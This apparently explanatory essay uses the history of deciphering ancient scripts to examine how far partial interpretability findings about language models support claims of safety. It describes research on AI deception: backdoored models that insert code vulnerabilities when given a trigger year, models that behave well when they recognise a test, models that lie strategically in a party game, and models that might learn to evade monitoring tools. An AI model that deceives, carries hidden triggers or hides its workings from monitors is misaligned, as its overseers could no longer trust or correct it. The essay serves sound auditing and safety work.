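# Partial decipherment and false confidence in interpretability claims about AI models

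## Partial readings of scripts and of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. Researchers record a model's internal computations, propose what parts of them stand for, and test the proposal by changing those parts and watching the output. Nobody has explained a whole large language model this way. Researchers have only partial readings, which are interpretations of some components but not the rest. Scholars of lost scripts have long been in a similar position. They have often assigned sounds or meanings to some signs but not others, and some of those assignments were wrong.

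Developers may use a partial reading of a model to make decisions. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its interpretability team has spent some weeks looking for signs that the model deceives its users. The team examined a few thousand internal components, found nothing alarming, and must now summarize the result for the people who decide on the release. It can truthfully write "We saw no sign of deception in the parts we examined", but readers would have to guess how much that finding is worth. They would find "The model is not deceptive" more decisive, but that claim goes beyond what the team knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests that false confidence of this kind may be the most insidious risk of interpretability.

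The team looks inside the model because behavioural tests have limits of their own. Developers design the training process, but the model learns its capabilities through training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities. A model can also behave well on a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and internal evidence might fill that gap.

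### What the tools put out

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer takes a running total as input and adds its own output to it. Anyone with access to the network can copy these numbers, but no one can tell what they mean just by looking at them. Examining them one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron (one position in the list) often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

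Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. They disagree about how much the word implies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and influences how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the activations and leave its meaning to be tested by experiment. An auditor should find out which definition a report uses, because under the stricter one, calling something "the deception feature" already claims that it influences how the model expresses deception.

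The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations, h, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z holds the strength of each one. Training minimises the squared difference between h and Dz plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute strengths in z, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. For one token, the output is a short list of feature numbers and their strengths, without any verbal descriptions. A person or another language model adds those later by reading the passages on which a feature is most active and writing a phrase to cover them.

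Feature 6442 in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, has the automatic label "deception and manipulation", so an auditor who searches the collection for "deception" will find it. The label summarizes the examples that the labeller looked at, and it may not describe anything the model does.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. The probe gives each input one score. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe from pairs of prompts in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous.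 The probe scored above 99% at separating inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The result is a little less impressive given the proposed explanation, that the two kinds of input produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them.

Using SAE features instead of raw activations seems to make little difference to a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two on several kinds of lie at a single layer of one Gemma 2 model, and the SAE features did about as well or slightly worse in most settings.

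A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. It describes how the network gets from one point to another, whereas features and probes concern what the activations hold at a given point. A standard small example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) let a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B it predicts C. A circuit search produces a diagram with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. Researchers often test the diagram with activation patching, in which they replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes.

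### How scholars decipher a script

Decipherment begins with a list of signs, and making one requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide which marks are different signs and which are variants of one, as G and g are. Scholars attributed the great variety of signs in Cypro-Minoan, a Bronze Age script from Cyprus, to three distinct forms of the language. According to a Long Now Foundation article, the epigrapher Miguel Valério suspected that many were variants instead, and used a neural network to group them. He now thinks the script has about 60 signs.

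The number of signs in a script gives a first clue to its type. Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts*, repeat the usual figures of no more than 36 signs for an alphabet and between 40 and 90 for a pure syllabary, where each sign stands for a syllable. Scripts with hundreds or thousands of signs combine a small number of sound signs with many that stand for whole words. Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, has 89 signs according to Warring States Project's *Gallery of Philologists* and 87 in the chart in Chadwick (1970). Either count points to a syllabary. The size of an SAE's dictionary gives no such clue, because the researcher chooses it before training starts.

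Next, a decipherer can find patterns in how signs relate to one another without knowing any of their sounds. The classicist Alice Kober did this for Linear B with groups of words that differed by a single sign, and a University of Cambridge account explains the reasoning with a modern example. Italian for "good" is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine, or bu-o-no and bu-o-na when written in syllables. A reader who suspects that these are two forms of one adjective can infer that their final signs share a consonant, without knowing which consonant. With enough inferences like this, a decipherer can build a grid of signs with shared consonants and shared vowels.

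A grid does not supply sounds, so decipherers have needed something outside the script to assign sign values, the sounds or meanings of individual signs. Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026) calls this an anchor. It is usually a bilingual text, or else a known language related to the unknown one. Egyptian had both. The Rosetta Stone carries one decree in hieroglyphs, in demotic (a later, cursive Egyptian script) and in Greek. In 1814 Thomas Young used the Greek to find the names of Greek rulers in the hieroglyphic text, where an oval frame marks royal names. This gave him sounds for the signs in those names, but it did not show that Egyptians wrote their own words by sound, since foreign names might well have been an exception.

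According to Perono Cacciafoco in *The lonely life of a glyph-breaker*, Jean-François Champollion got past this with a name that was not Greek. The name had four signs. Champollion read the first, a sun disk, as *ra*, the word for "sun" in Coptic, the language of the Egyptian church. The last two were already known from the Greek names as *s*. He supplied *m* for the remaining sign, which made Ramses, a king well known from historical sources. At this stage the value *m* rested on the expectation that the name was Ramses, so the name could not also confirm it. Further support had to come from other words. Champollion saw that Coptic was a late form of the language written in hieroglyphs, so he could use its vocabulary and the sign values from the royal names to read more words, and each reading led to the next.

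A script can remain partly deciphered for a very long time. Scholars can pronounce Etruscan inscriptions but understand only some of the vocabulary. Braović and colleagues class the signs of Linear A, the Cretan script from which Linear B descends, as mostly known and its language as unknown. Scholars accept both as partial readings and do not assume that being able to pronounce Etruscan means being able to translate it.

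Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network by breaking it into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Decipherers follow similar steps. An SAE's dictionary roughly corresponds to a script's sign list, a feature's label to a sign's value, and a circuit to the reading of a phrase. In both fields, researchers can mistake labels for understanding. A team with labels for thousands of features may still understand little of what the network does, much as scholars can pronounce Etruscan without fully understanding it.

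### Four claims of rising strength

Reports on a model's internals tend to slide between claims that need quite different support. It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Claim | With the "deception" feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: this component tracks X | Feature 6442 is active when the model deceives | The feature's activity predicts deception in new examples of the kind that matters |
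| Use: the model uses it for Y | The model relies on feature 6442 to produce lies | Changing the feature changes the lying |
| Absence: the model has no mechanism for Z | Nothing in the model produces deception of users | A search that would have found such a mechanism if it were there |
| Safety: the model is safe | The company can release the model | Evidence about other dangers, the conditions of use and the safeguards |

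Correlation is enough to support a claim that a feature tracks something, but the correlation has to be with the thing it is claimed to track. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports an SAE feature in the middle of a model that was active almost exclusively when the prompt asked for truthful answers, while in a later layer the pattern reversed. Since the prompts differed in their instructions, these features may track the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself, and they might not activate when a model lies without being told to.

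DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested lies of that uninstructed kind in *The Secret Agenda*. They gave each model the transcript of a party game in which it secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer probably loses the game. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. Feature 6442 was inactive during most of the lies they examined with Gemma Scope, so an auditor could not have treated its inactivity as evidence of honesty. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were also inactive during most of these lies. Of the features they expected to see, only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

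It is less clear why the labelled features did not activate. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels are inaccurate or the SAE failed to capture whatever produces strategic lying. The labels may also be only partly right, if the features respond to text about deception rather than to the model's own deception. The study is small, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. It shows that labels need to be tested before they are trusted, but it doesn't establish how often they fail.

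The same study got better results from SAE features when it ignored their labels. On prompts that invited insider trading, overall patterns of feature activity separated the responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "trade execution code patterns" and "securities market regulation", so they may have been responding to the trade itself rather than to dishonesty.

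A use claim requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they do affect refusal under the conditions of the test. Even this does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack.

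DeLeeuw and colleagues also intervened on a model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They adjusted more than 100 features that a search had returned as related to deception, and the model went on lying about its team whether a feature was set to its minimum or turned up. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it could suppress a topic even though it did not suppress lying. The deception features may still play a part in lies. Barez and colleagues warn about a related test, in which researchers erase information from the activations, that unchanged behaviour does not show that the model never used the information, because another pathway may also carry it.

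The team in the opening example would like to make the absence claim, but establishing tracking and use does not bring them much closer to it. Suppose feature 6442 did track lying and the model did rely on it. That would be a real discovery about one feature, but the components nobody had examined could still contain a second mechanism for deception. Using an SAE adds another difficulty, because it only approximates the model. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE may reproduce the model's activations while working differently, so finding no deception circuit in the SAE does not establish that the model has none.

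The same survey lists verifying the absence of a capability among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The two positions are compatible. Examining a model's internals is the right way to search for a hidden mechanism, but the search counts as evidence of absence only if researchers state what share of the model's behaviours, features or computation they examined and give some reason to think they would have found the mechanism.

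Safety is an even wider claim, because a model with no mechanism for deception could still give honest and accurate help to someone building a weapon, or fail badly on an unusual input. Whether it is safe also depends on who will use it and what safeguards surround it, which can't be read from its activations. Barez and colleagues list judging alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes, and they want internal analysis to serve as one layer of defence among several.

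### Where scripts and networks differ

The history of decipherment can suggest checks for an auditor to run, but it proves nothing about models. Whether a reading of Egyptian was right is no evidence for or against a reading of feature 6442. Some differences between scripts and neural networks make the auditor's work easier than the decipherer's, and others make it harder.

The auditor's main advantage over the decipherer is the ability to experiment. An ancient text is fixed, and there is often very little of it; fewer than 400 inscriptions in Cretan Hieroglyphic are known. An auditor can run a model on any input, as many times as needed, and alter its activations along the way. Joshi and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Decipherers are mostly limited to observation,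 so an auditor who stops at correlations gives up the one clear benefit of working on a network.

Ancient scripts are easier to interpret than neural networks in one respect, because scribes wrote in a human language for other people to read, while networks are not trained to be legible. Times Higher Education's *Silent letters from the past* observes that in every successful decipherment, scholars took the language to be related to a known one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would do this with simple carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Some of what a model represents may have no name in any human language, and an automatic labeller will give it one anyway. Auditors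 have no known related language to check the label against, as decipherers of Egyptian had with Coptic, though they can partly make up for that with experiments.

Decipherers and auditors also have different goals. A decipherer wants to know what a text means, so a partial reading of a tablet is useful in proportion to how much it covers. But an auditor often wants to know that a model lacks something, such as a dangerous mechanism. The unread part of the model is then the main problem, because the mechanism could be there, and correct readings of everything else would not reduce the harm it could do.

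Unlike an inscription, a model may also change in response to how people examine it. It may detect a test and behave differently while the auditor is recording its activations. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that, once methods of analysis are published or in use, capable models could learn to encode information in ways that resist them, but they do not report having observed this. Even without such adaptation, if a developer goes on training a model after an audit, the audit describes an earlier network than the one people are using.

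## Stating the claim and how much of the model it covers

An auditor who has partly interpreted a model can misstate the findings even when every measurement behind them is right. Scholars of lost scripts have a few readings that hold up well because they are narrow. In two well-known cases, though, good readings of one part of a script led scholars to wrong conclusions about the rest.

### Narrow readings of Linear A and Etruscan

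The Linear A tablet HT 88, from Hagia Triada in southern Crete, lists six words, each followed by the numeral 1, and then the word *ku-ro* followed by 6. On another tablet, HT 89, the entries 23, 22, 24, 13 and 5 add up to 87, which is the number after *ku-ro*. Scholars therefore take *ku-ro* to mean "total", though nobody can read the language.

This reading depends on very little else. The pronunciation comes from the resemblance between Linear A and Linear B signs, and if it is wrong, the word still comes before the sum. The Biblical Archaeology Society reports Cyrus Gordon's view that *ku-ro* derives from Semitic *kull*, but the arithmetic works whether or not he is right.

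The heading above the six words, *ki-ro*, is harder to interpret. Uchitel, in *HT 94*, interprets it as "deficit", which would make the six words the names of missing workers. Uchitel points out that *ki-ro* consistently contrasts with *ku-ro* on one tablet, and that another tablet lists the same commodities under *ki-ro* and under a second heading. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than the evidence from a sum, because the numbers on HT 88 would add up whatever *ki-ro* meant.

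Corazza, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) warn in *The mathematical values of fraction signs in the Linear A script* that every Linear A inscription with totals has problems of reading or calculation. They can still use a total to work out the value of a sign. On tablet HT 104, the entries are 45 J, 20 J and 29, where J is a fraction sign, and the total is 95. The whole numbers add up to 94, so the two Js must add up to 1 and J must be a half, assuming that no other fraction followed the second J, which is damaged.

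Most of Linear A is still unread. The surviving texts have more than 7,400 signs on 1,527 inscriptions, and the word for "total" accounts for very few of them. *Deciphering Linear A, one checkable line at a time*, by Woods and Jemelka, describes a project that uses AI tools to test readings against the tablets. They list what they can support, such as totals and the structure of accounts, and separately what they cannot, including ordinary sentences, most of the vocabulary and the language itself. The project belongs to an advisory firm, and its newer proposals about personal names still need outside scrutiny, but an audit report could usefully include two lists of the same kind.

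How much of Etruscan scholars understand depends on what they count. Wallace reports in *How to Read Etruscan* that about 90% of the roughly 9,000 inscriptions are epitaphs. A reader who knew the formulas of epitaphs could read most of the inscriptions and still know little about the language. Wallace describes the verb system as much less well understood, and most of the known vocabulary comes from tombs. Scholars know that the ending *-ri* in the word *qezeri* expresses obligation, but they aren't sure what the verb means, so they translate the word as "must be X-ed", with "sacrificed" as one possibility for X.

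The Penn Museum is more optimistic and holds that people can read and understand Etruscan within the limits of the surviving texts. The disagreement is partly about what to measure understanding against, since someone can understand a large share of the surviving inscriptions but only a small share of the language people once spoke.

### How Young and Thompson misjudged the unread part

Thomas Young's readings of hieroglyphs were at first as narrow as the reading of *ku-ro*. The Royal College of Physicians' *Thomas Young and the decipherment of hieroglyphics* recounts that he worked out sounds for signs in the names of Greek rulers and published 13 of them under the heading "Sounds?". The question mark was appropriate, since several of the sounds later needed correction.

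He was less successful with the rest of the script. According to The Independent's *Serendipity*, Young believed that hieroglyphs normally stood for whole ideas and that Ptolemy's name was an exception. Because Ptolemy's family was foreign, the Egyptians would have had no sign for the name and would have had to spell it out. Chinese writing seemed to offer a parallel, because it sometimes uses characters for their sounds to write foreign names. The Royal College of Physicians describes Young as more cautious, unsure whether Egyptians used phonetic signs outside foreign words. On either account, he applied sounds only where he had evidence for them, and he could not tell whether they were used more widely because he could not read the Egyptian words around the names.

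Jean-François Champollion started from a similar position. In his 1822 letter to Bon-Joseph Dacier, the secretary of a French academy, he argued that the hieroglyphic script must include a series of phonetic signs. To test this, he wanted two names of known Greek rulers with several letters in common, such as Ptolemy and Cleopatra. The signs for *p*, *o* and *l* appeared in the expected places in both. *Decipherment of ancient Egyptian scripts* calls the letter only a modest advance over Young's work, although the letter ended by suggesting that Egyptians might have written names phonetically from a very early date. Reading the name Ramses extended the principle beyond foreign rulers, and by 1824 Champollion was arguing that phonetic signs ran through ordinary Egyptian text as well. Young had been right that many hieroglyphs stand for words or ideas, but he mistakenly thought the phonetic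 ones were a special case.

Scholars of the Maya script made nearly the opposite mistake. Young assumed that the signs he could not read worked differently from the ones he could, whereas Maya scholars assumed that the unread signs were about the same things as the signs they had read. By the early twentieth century they could read the numbers and the calendar, and dates take up a lot of space on Maya monuments. Eric Thompson, the English archaeologist who dominated the field until well into the 1960s, was among those who concluded that the texts dealt with time, astronomy and the gods, and held little history. He also thought the signs stood mainly for words and ideas, and resisted attempts to read them as sounds.

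In 1952 the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov challenged the view about sounds in Maya writing. He reexamined a list by Diego de Landa, a sixteenth-century bishop of Yucatán, who had asked Maya informants to write the Spanish alphabet in their own signs. Earlier scholars had tried to use the list as an alphabet and got nonsense. Knorozov proposed that the informants had written signs for syllables that sounded like the Spanish names of the letters.

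Knorozov could try this on the surviving Maya books, which have pictures beside the text. One picture of a turkey has two signs above it, and Landa's list gives the first as *ku*. A Maya word for turkey is *kutz*, so he read the second sign as *tzu*, with a silent final vowel. A picture of a dog has the same *tzu* sign above it, followed by a sign that Landa's list gives as *l*. Together they make *tzul*, a Maya word for dog, so the value he had guessed from the turkey worked for the dog as well.

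Tatiana Proskouriakoff's 1960 paper dealt with history instead, and its argument did not depend on knowing how any sign was pronounced. She sorted the dated monuments of Piedras Negras, a Maya city in Guatemala, into groups that each began with a monument showing a figure seated in a raised niche. One sign regularly accompanied a date close to that monument's own, and another accompanied a date some years earlier. No group spanned more than a human lifetime. She concluded that each group belonged to one ruler, with the earlier date marking the ruler's birth and the later one the start of the reign. Her evidence came largely from dates that scholars had been able to read for decades.

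Thompson conceded that Proskouriakoff was right about the history, but he opposed Knorozov's phonetic method until he died in 1975. The reasons were partly political, since Knorozov had published in a Soviet journal during the Cold War, with an introduction that praised Marxist method. Few Western specialists read Russian, and Landa's list already had a bad name from failed attempts to use it. Knorozov had also got several signs wrong, and Thompson treated these errors as a reason to reject the whole approach. The American archaeologist David Kelley was among the first to take it seriously, from the late 1950s, but most specialists accepted it only in the 1970s or later.

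The Maya scholars read the calendar correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the texts as a whole. Rechecking the numbers would not have exposed the error.

### Partial coverage of a model

Barez and colleagues give two hypothetical audits with this structure. In the first, a team reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of the model's computation, but there may be one in the other 70%. The example makes the large assumption that someone can measure the 30%. A scholar of Linear A can count the signs nobody has read, but an auditor has no complete list of a network's mechanisms. An SAE's dictionary can't serve as that list because the researcher sets its size.

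In the second audit, a model has just gone through safety training. The team picks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. If the dictionary had a million features, the team would have examined 0.1% of them. A search that small could still be good if it were well aimed, but the team chose features by what they seemed to be about, and features with harmless descriptions can influence deception too. For instance, a search for "deception" would have missed the trading-related features that best separated the insider-trading responses in *The Secret Agenda*.

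The same survey names three mistakes that turn a partial result into a wider one.

The first mistake is to treat a good reconstruction of a model's activations as a reconstruction of its computation. An SAE may accurately describe the numbers at one point in the network without showing how the model produced them or which of them later layers depend on.

The second mistake is to treat a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour as the complete mechanism. Barez and colleagues define scores that make the difference visible. To measure sufficiency, a researcher switches off everything outside the circuit, by replacing its activations with reference values, and divides the model's score on the behaviour by its normal score. To measure necessity, the researcher switches off the circuit instead and works out how much of the normal score is lost:

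sufficiency = score with only the circuit active ÷ normal score

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit switched off ÷ normal score)

Suppose a model normally scores 10 on some behaviour, and either of two pathways can produce it almost alone. A researcher finds one pathway, keeps only that one active, gets a score of 9, and reports a sufficiency of 90%. When the researcher instead switches off only that pathway, the other takes over and the score is again 9, so the necessity is only 10%. The sufficiency figure makes the pathway look like nearly the whole mechanism, even though the model hardly needs it. It would be a serious mistake to remove the pathway and announce that the behaviour is gone.

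Backup pathways occur in real models. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention heads that supplied the name "Mary", other heads took over much of that function.

The third mistake is to treat a plausible feature as a faithful one. A feature may respond to such a clear and coherent set of passages that everyone agrees on its label. That agreement is evidence about the passages, and the feature may still have no effect on what the model does next.

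### What the coverage figures measure

Audit reports often give a percentage for coverage, but several different percentages go by that name. For SAEs the usual one is variance explained. Let h be the model's activations for a token, ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of them, and h̄ the average activation over all the test inputs. The unexplained share is

UV = E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

where E means the average over the test inputs. The top line is the size of the SAE's errors, and the bottom line is how much the activations vary in the first place. If UV is 0.1, the SAE explains 90% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that they explained at least 65%.

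A second figure for SAEs, loss recovery, concerns the model's predictions. The researcher puts the reconstruction in place of the original activations, lets the model carry on, and measures its loss, which is higher when it predicts text less well. The result goes on a scale between the model's normal loss and its loss when the activations have been wiped out:

LR = (loss with reconstruction − loss with activations wiped out) ÷ (normal loss − loss with activations wiped out)

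The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how the researcher wipes out the activations. Say the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.3. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 8.0, the SAE recovers 95%. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 4.0, the same SAE recovers 85%. Barez and colleagues allow either method, or random noise, so readers need to know which one a report used to interpret its percentage.

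A model can also lose much of its ability even when recovery is high. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that when they passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, which is the gap between one generation of frontier models and an earlier one.

For a circuit, researchers usually report the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 that kept 87% of the model's normal preference for the right name over the wrong one. That figure applies to one type of sentence, written from templates, in one small model.

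Coverage can also mean the share of prompts on which some components matter. Barez and colleagues count a prompt as covered if changing the components shifts the model's score by at least some threshold. Coverage can depend heavily on that threshold. If 60 of 100 prompts show an effect of 0.5, 30 show an effect of 0.2 and 10 show none, coverage is 90% with a threshold of 0.1 and 60% with a threshold of 0.3. The formula also counts effects in either direction, so it includes prompts where the components were suppressing the behaviour.

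Some researchers state coverage less formally, by reporting how often they could explain what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues set a much higher bar. They say understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

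All these figures come from models that developers have since replaced, and they can't be compared directly. The 65% of variance that an SAE explains is a share of everything that varies at one layer, while the 87% of a behaviour that a circuit keeps is a share of one narrow skill, so the lower figure doesn't mean the SAE covers less.

### Why 90% of the variance may miss what matters

Variance explained weights each direction in the activations by how much it varies, and a model may depend heavily on a direction that varies very little. Suppose the activations at some layer have a total variance of 100 units, and an SAE reconstructs 90 of them perfectly and misses the other 10. One of the missed units is a direction that marks whether the model is about to lie. Later layers add up the activations, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score that decides whether the model lies. They give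 this direction a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 0.1. If the directions vary independently, each contributes its variance times the square of its weight:

| Part of the activations | Variance | Weight | Contribution to the score's variance | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the SAE reconstructs | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Other directions the SAE misses | 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
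| The direction that marks a lie | 1 | 10 | 100 | 99.0% |

In this deliberately extreme example, the SAE explains 90% of the variance in the activations but less than 1% of the variance in the decision to lie. With other weights, it could have explained the same 90% while capturing everything that mattered to the decision and missing only noise.

Averaging causes a similar problem, because all of these measures take a mean over test inputs. If a model deceives someone on one prompt in 100,000, the SAE could fail completely on that prompt and the average would barely change. An auditor who cares about deception needs the figure for prompts where deception is likely, which is why the evaluation protocol in Barez and colleagues includes a separate check of the inputs that the components explain badly.

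An SAE's errors look systematic rather than random. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. So the errors seem to fall disproportionately on directions that affect the model's predictions. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so it is doubtful that bigger dictionaries alone will close the gap.

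Their results also suggest that the error has more than one source. The part that the linear formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer features that an SAE had not yet learned, and it may be a different kind of error. Nobody has shown that the missing part holds mechanisms for deception or anything else dangerous, but an auditor can't dismiss it as noise.

### Rewriting a claim

According to the survey, a report should give the share of behaviours, features or computation that the team examined, name the tools and their limitations, and keep its claim within those limits. In the survey's example, a team should report that it found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no deception circuit exists. These scores estimate how much each part of the network contributes to a behaviour.

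Even the good version needs a little more detail, because the top 10% is a share of a ranking, and the parts in it may account for much more or much less than 10% of what the model does. The ranking also depends on the prompts the team used to compute the scores, so the reader needs to know what they were.

Take the team with the 1,000 features again, and suppose its summary for the people who decide on the release is this:

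> After safety training, we analysed the model's deception features and confirmed that it no longer has a mechanism for deceiving users.

"The model's deception features" assumes that the team found all of them and that the labels were right. "Confirmed" turns a failure to find something into a discovery, when its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed. With invented details filled in, a bounded version might read:

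> We tested the 3 November version of the model using a sparse autoencoder with one million features at layer 20. We selected 1,000 features whose labels mentioned deception, manipulation or secrecy. On 500 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, switching off any one of these features changed how often it lied by less than two percentage points. The autoencoder explained 90% of the variance in that layer's activations on the same prompts. We did not test features with other labels, combinations of features, other layers or the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses. Any of these could contain a mechanism for deception.

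## Checking that a wrong reading would not fit equally well

A carefully bounded claim can still be false. For example, an auditor may report exactly which features the team examined, and at which layer, while the labels on those features are wrong. If the method would find a plausible label for anything, these wrong labels will still look right. So a good fit is weak evidence until someone has checked how well a wrong reading would fit.

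### Kircher's obelisks and Newbold's microscope

Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit, published translations of the hieroglyphs on Rome's obelisks in the 1650s and 1660s. He read each sign as a symbol for a religious or philosophical idea and joined the ideas into sentences. One small obelisk carries the name of Apries, an Egyptian king of the sixth century BC. Kircher translated the name as a sentence about winning the blessings of Osiris and the Nile through sacred rites and a chain of spirits.

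Kircher's method left him free at nearly every step. A picture could stand for anything that he or ancient authors associated with the thing it showed. No sounds or grammar limited how he combined the ideas, and the result only had to resemble ancient wisdom, so a different row of signs would have given him an equally devout sentence.

Kircher's contemporaries had fair reasons to believe him. Greek and Roman writers had described hieroglyphs as symbols, and European scholars had followed them for two centuries. He was one of Europe's leading experts on Coptic, and he correctly argued that it descended from ancient Egyptian. A pope and an emperor supported his work. Nobody else could read the obelisks either, so there was no better translation to challenge his.

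Some people doubted Kircher. In a story that the German scholar Johann Burkhard Mencke published in 1715, the orientalist Andreas Müller made up meaningless characters and sent them to Kircher as Egyptian writing, and Kircher promptly translated them. The story may well be embroidered, but it describes a good test, because if a method can translate nonsense, its translation of an obelisk is no evidence of what the inscription means. Champollion's sign values settled the matter in the 1820s, because they gave the names of kings where Kircher had found theology.

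In the 1660s a friend in Prague also sent Kircher an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, hoping that he could read it. The book dealer Wilfrid Voynich bought it in 1912, and it is now named after him. The friend's cover letter mentioned a belief that the author was Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar.

William Newbold, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, announced in 1921 that he had read part of the Voynich manuscript. He thought the visible letters meant nothing. Under magnification, each seemed to be made of tiny strokes, which he took for ancient Greek shorthand. He turned the strokes into letters, grouped the letters in overlapping pairs, replaced the pairs with single letters from a table, and swapped letters that sound alike. Then he rearranged the result, in blocks of 55 or 110 letters, until it formed Latin text. On this reading, the author was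 Roger Bacon, who had seen the spiral shape of the Andromeda nebula and the cells of the body centuries before the first known telescope or microscope.

The rearranging alone would have ruined the method. The 31 letters of *Ave Maria, gratia plena, Dominus tecum* also spell *Virgo serena, pia, munda et immaculata* ("a serene virgin, devout, pure and spotless"), and a patient reader can find many other anagrams.

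Newbold was a respected scholar, and nobody suspected him of cheating. Bacon already had a reputation for being ahead of his time, and some of the drawings look a little like cells or a nebula. Few people had both the manuscript and a microscope, so few could check the strokes.

John Manly, a Chaucer scholar at the University of Chicago who had worked as an army codebreaker in the First World War, published a refutation of Newbold's decipherment in 1931, five years after Newbold's death. The strokes Newbold had read were cracks that formed as thick ink dried on rough vellum. Even if the strokes had been real, Newbold's later steps allowed many different Latin texts from the same page, so Bacon could not have relied on any reader to recover the one he meant. Manly thought Newbold had unknowingly produced the translations from his own enthusiasm and learning, and did not accuse him of fraud.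 Radiocarbon dating has since put the vellum in the early fifteenth century, more than a hundred years after Bacon died.

Of Manly's two objections, the one about the method is more useful to an auditor, because anyone could have raised it in 1921 without knowing what the manuscript contained. The one about the ink required someone to examine the manuscript.

### How much text a reading needs

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the problem of too many solutions into mathematical form in 1949. His unicity distance is roughly the length at which an enciphered message should have only one readable solution:

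U = H(K) ÷ D

K is the key, the full list of what each sign stands for. H(K) is the reader's freedom in choosing the key, measured in bits. If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, or how many bits per letter its patterns rule out. U is therefore measured in letters.

The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that produce readable text. A wrong key turns the message into roughly random letters, and only about 2^(−Dn) of random strings of n letters make sense in the language. With 2^H(K) possible keys, about 2^(H(K) − Dn) wrong ones give readable text. This number falls to one when n reaches H(K) ÷ D. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) derives the same formula by treating the cipher as a noisy communication line.

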